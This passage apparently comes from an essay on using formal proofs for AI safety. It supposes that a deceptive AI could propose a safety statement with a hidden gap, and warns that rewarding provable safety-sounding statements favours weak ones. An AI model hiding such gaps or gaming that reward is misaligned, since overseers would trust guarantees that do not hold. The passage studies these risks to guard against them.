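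Researchers could ask AI systems to propose the statements too. This would be risky if they rewarded an AI for statements that sound like safety and have proofs, because weak statements are usually easier to prove. The man with the operating system made such a mistake by accident, but a deceptive AI could deliberately propose a statement with a gap that its readers don't know about. The readers would then need the AI to tell them about the gap, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again.

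People can also read a short statement without understanding what it covers. The claim that Pr[C(M(G(z))) = 1] is below one in a trillion fits on one line. G generates prompts, M is the model and C is the catastrophe detector. Mathlib builds ζ from definitions a mathematician can read, but G, M and C are each networks that may have billions of weights. A computer could check a proof of the claim even if nobody knew whether C recognizes a catastrophe.
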